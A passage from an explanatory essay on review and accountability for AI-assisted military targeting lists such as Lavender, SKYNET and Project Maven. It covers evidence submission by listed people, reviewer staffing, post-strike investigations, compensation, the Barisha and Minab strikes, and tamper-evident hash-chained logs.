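None of these reviewers would know what the listed person knows, so he or his relatives also need a way to send information. A government could accept documents from anyone who fears being on a list, without saying whether that person is on one. It would send everyone the same acknowledgement and, if there was a file, pass the material to the advocate or reviewing officer. Jalal could have sent the names of people who knew about his peace work, and the Americans could have checked them without telling him whether he was listed.

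Sending evidence does not help anyone escape, because the sender learns nothing new. Real militants would send false evidence, but reviewers can check it as they should check an informant's accusation. If thousands of people wrote in, staff could first set aside submissions from the many who had no file.

The sender also needs protection, because an email or a visit to a consulate could reveal where he is. He will not write if he expects to be attacked as a result. The government could promise not to use anything from the submission to locate him for a strike. He might trust a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation more as a go-between. The same office could arrange surrenders, with a time, a place and a ban on attacking him while he travels there.

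An armed force could not suspend attacks during a battle every time someone claimed to be innocent. The law of war already protects combatants who clearly surrender, but a person inside a building may have no way to show a drone crew that he wants to give up. A mailbox therefore mainly helps people whom a government follows for weeks or months.

### Lists of thousands and attacks within minutes

Even a fair procedure could fail if there are too many cases. Suppose a judge, an advocate and their staff together spend 20 hours on each name once a year, and each person works 1,600 hours a year. These hours are invented, but the list sizes are those reported for the coalition's list in Afghanistan and for Lavender at its peak.

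| List | Names | Hours per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint Prioritized Effects List | 2,058 | 41,160 | 26 |
| Lavender | 37,000 | 740,000 | 463 |

A military coalition can easily spare twenty-six people. But reviewing all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in the six weeks it reportedly took to produce them would require more than 2,000 people working 60 hours a week.

The objections about speed and numbers are weak for named lists outside active battle, such as the CIA's former list in Yemen. The Americans had about 20 months to review the al-Aulaqi designation, and the Ombudsperson's basic procedure takes about six months. A court or board with an advocate could review every name, except when the person is about to carry out an attack. Secrecy is still a serious objection, but judges already handle secret evidence in surveillance and sanctions cases.

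In active battle, nobody can hold a hearing on each of the 4,000 dynamic targets that American forces attacked in Iran. An outside reviewer could instead check the rules and software beforehand, then check random samples of target files during the campaign. If 20 of 200 sampled files were wrong, the reviewer could suspend the responsible source, threshold or software version. This would not save the people already attacked, but it could protect others whose files contain the same mistake.

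Lavender's list falls between these two cases. It consisted of named people, many of whom the army presumably could not attack for days or weeks, but it was produced in the middle of a war. Commanders could have an independent reviewer check the names that depend most on a score and a sample of the rest. This would let some fighters live longer, and commanders may object to it for that reason, but they can designate fewer people if they cannot review 37,000.

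Buildings need a different procedure because they do not move and often have owners who can speak for them. Schools, hospitals and aid organisations could send their locations to a register that planners must check. Registration alone is not enough, because Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, before an American gunship attacked it in October 2015 and killed 42 people.

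### Israel's duty to investigate

A review after an attack can be less hurried, because the target can no longer escape. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required a thorough, independent investigation of the circumstances of the attack and whether the army had identified the right person. It added that the state should, in appropriate cases, compensate innocent civilians harmed in the attack. Investigators must therefore examine the designation as well as whether the bomb hit its intended point.

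The best-known investigation under this approach concerned an earlier attack, in July 2002, when an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas military leader. The bomb killed him, his assistant and at least 13 civilians, many of them children. The government appointed a commission in 2008, after lawyers had gone to the Supreme Court. In 2011, nearly nine years after the bombing, the commission found that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, blamed an intelligence failure, and recommended no criminal proceedings.

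Compensation has become even harder to obtain. Israeli law exempts the state from liability for acts of war and bars most residents of Gaza from suing over the army's actions. The Supreme Court upheld the bar on suits in 2022. Even if an independent investigation established that the army had designated an innocent man, his family might still have no court in which to claim damages.

### What American forces may pay

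American law lets survivors ask for money but seldom entitles them to it. The Foreign Claims Act covers damage American forces cause abroad, such as in a traffic accident, but excludes combat. Lawsuits are subject to the same exclusion, and to the obstacles that defeated the al-Aulaqi family and Kareem.

The remaining option is an ex gratia payment, which a commander may offer to express sympathy without admitting fault. After the attack in Kunduz, the Pentagon offered $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury. Congress later allowed up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide, but the Pentagon reported that it made none in 2020.

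The rules are especially unhelpful to someone whom American forces wrongly designated, because they require the recipient to be friendly to the United States and the military's file describes him as an enemy. He or his relatives must get the designation overturned before they can receive anything, but no independent body exists to overturn it. Families of bystanders have a similar problem if analysts recorded the dead as fighters.

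A fairer process would let the claimant submit evidence to someone outside the unit that carried out the attack. That reviewer would see the video and target file, and would give written reasons for the decision. Some claimants would lie, and nobody may be able to visit a site in territory controlled by an armed group. But investigators already compare testimony with images, hospital records and phone data, and they can reject claims that this evidence contradicts.

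### The van at Barisha

A strike in the Syrian village of Barisha shows what can happen without such a process. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends when American helicopters attacked their vehicle. His friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

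The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the result. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven first disclosed in 2026 that software had played a part. According to Shabibi, Maven's vision model detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

Maven may have worked as intended, since it detected a vehicle that was there. Somebody then had to decide whether the people inside were a threat, and detecting a vehicle provides no evidence of that. But without Maven, the helicopter crews might never have noticed the men, so a tool can contribute to a wrongful death without making an error.

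Barakat could not have raised any of this in his claim because he did not know about Maven. It is also not public whether the officers who rejected his claim looked at what the software had displayed, or at how long the commander had to interpret it.

### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported on two American strikes in Iran. One hit the school in Minab, which the United States had wrongly recorded as a military site. The other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. Hindustan Times reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

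This is the most authoritative public finding so far on whether the Minab strike was lawful, but it is not a court judgment. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The report does not bind the United States or require it to pay compensation, though it could help prosecutors or later courts.

A prosecutor would also have to link the crime to individuals and show what they knew. An officer who honestly believed the building was military might have a defence, even if the armed forces had broken their duty to verify the target. The evidence would be stronger against a commander who knew the intelligence was old and bypassed a warning, as CNN's sources say senior commanders did. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for this war crime.

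There is also no obvious court to hear the case. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation. The Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States can veto a referral. American military courts have jurisdiction over US military personnel, so the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may have more practical effect than the UN report.

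### What an automated system has to keep

Any reviewer, whether a judge or a claims officer, needs to see what the people who approved the strike saw. With software this is harder than keeping a paper file, because both the data and the program change. A score calculated today may say nothing about the score a man had on the day of the attack. Besides the logs that help an army find its own mistakes, an outside review needs:

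- a frozen copy of the input data and of the exact model version, so that an expert can run the program again
- the origin of the labels used in training, and the names of the people who approved them
- a record that connects each nomination to the later designation and strike, or to the decision to reject it
- the original images, video and messages, including material that pointed towards civilian status
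- a note in every strike and claims file of which software contributed, even if it only detected a vehicle.

Zaidan could not show a link between a nomination and a later designation, because he could point to a SKYNET score but not to any decision based on it. With a complete record, a judge could have checked in private whether he was later designated, without telling him the answer.

An expert can also rerun a saved model without disputed data to check whether the nomination depended on it. Suppose a program marks everyone who scores above 80, and gave a man 86. An advocate proves that one of the phones in his file belonged to somebody else. The expert removes that phone's data, reruns the same model and gets 52, so the nomination depended on the mistake. If the score had stayed at 84, the reviewer would have to examine the rest of the evidence. The expert must remove everything derived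 from the phone, including contacts and journeys, or the error will still affect the result. The test shows why the program marked him, but a low score does not prove that he was a civilian.

The armed force should not be able to alter the records after a bad strike. A hash function can help, because it turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. Each new entry in the log gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

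hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint, H the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two. If someone later edits a record, its fingerprint and all those after it change. Every day, the armed force gives its latest fingerprint to a court or an inspector general. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the targets, but a log rewritten later will no longer match it. The method cannot detect an entry that was false when it was made, or an event that nobody recorded.

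Records also have to be kept long enough. The FBI agent's mistake came to light almost nine years after he made it, and the public learnt of Maven's role at Barisha about seven years after the strike. An armed force that deleted its video and old model versions after two or three years would have destroyed the evidence before anyone knew to ask for it.
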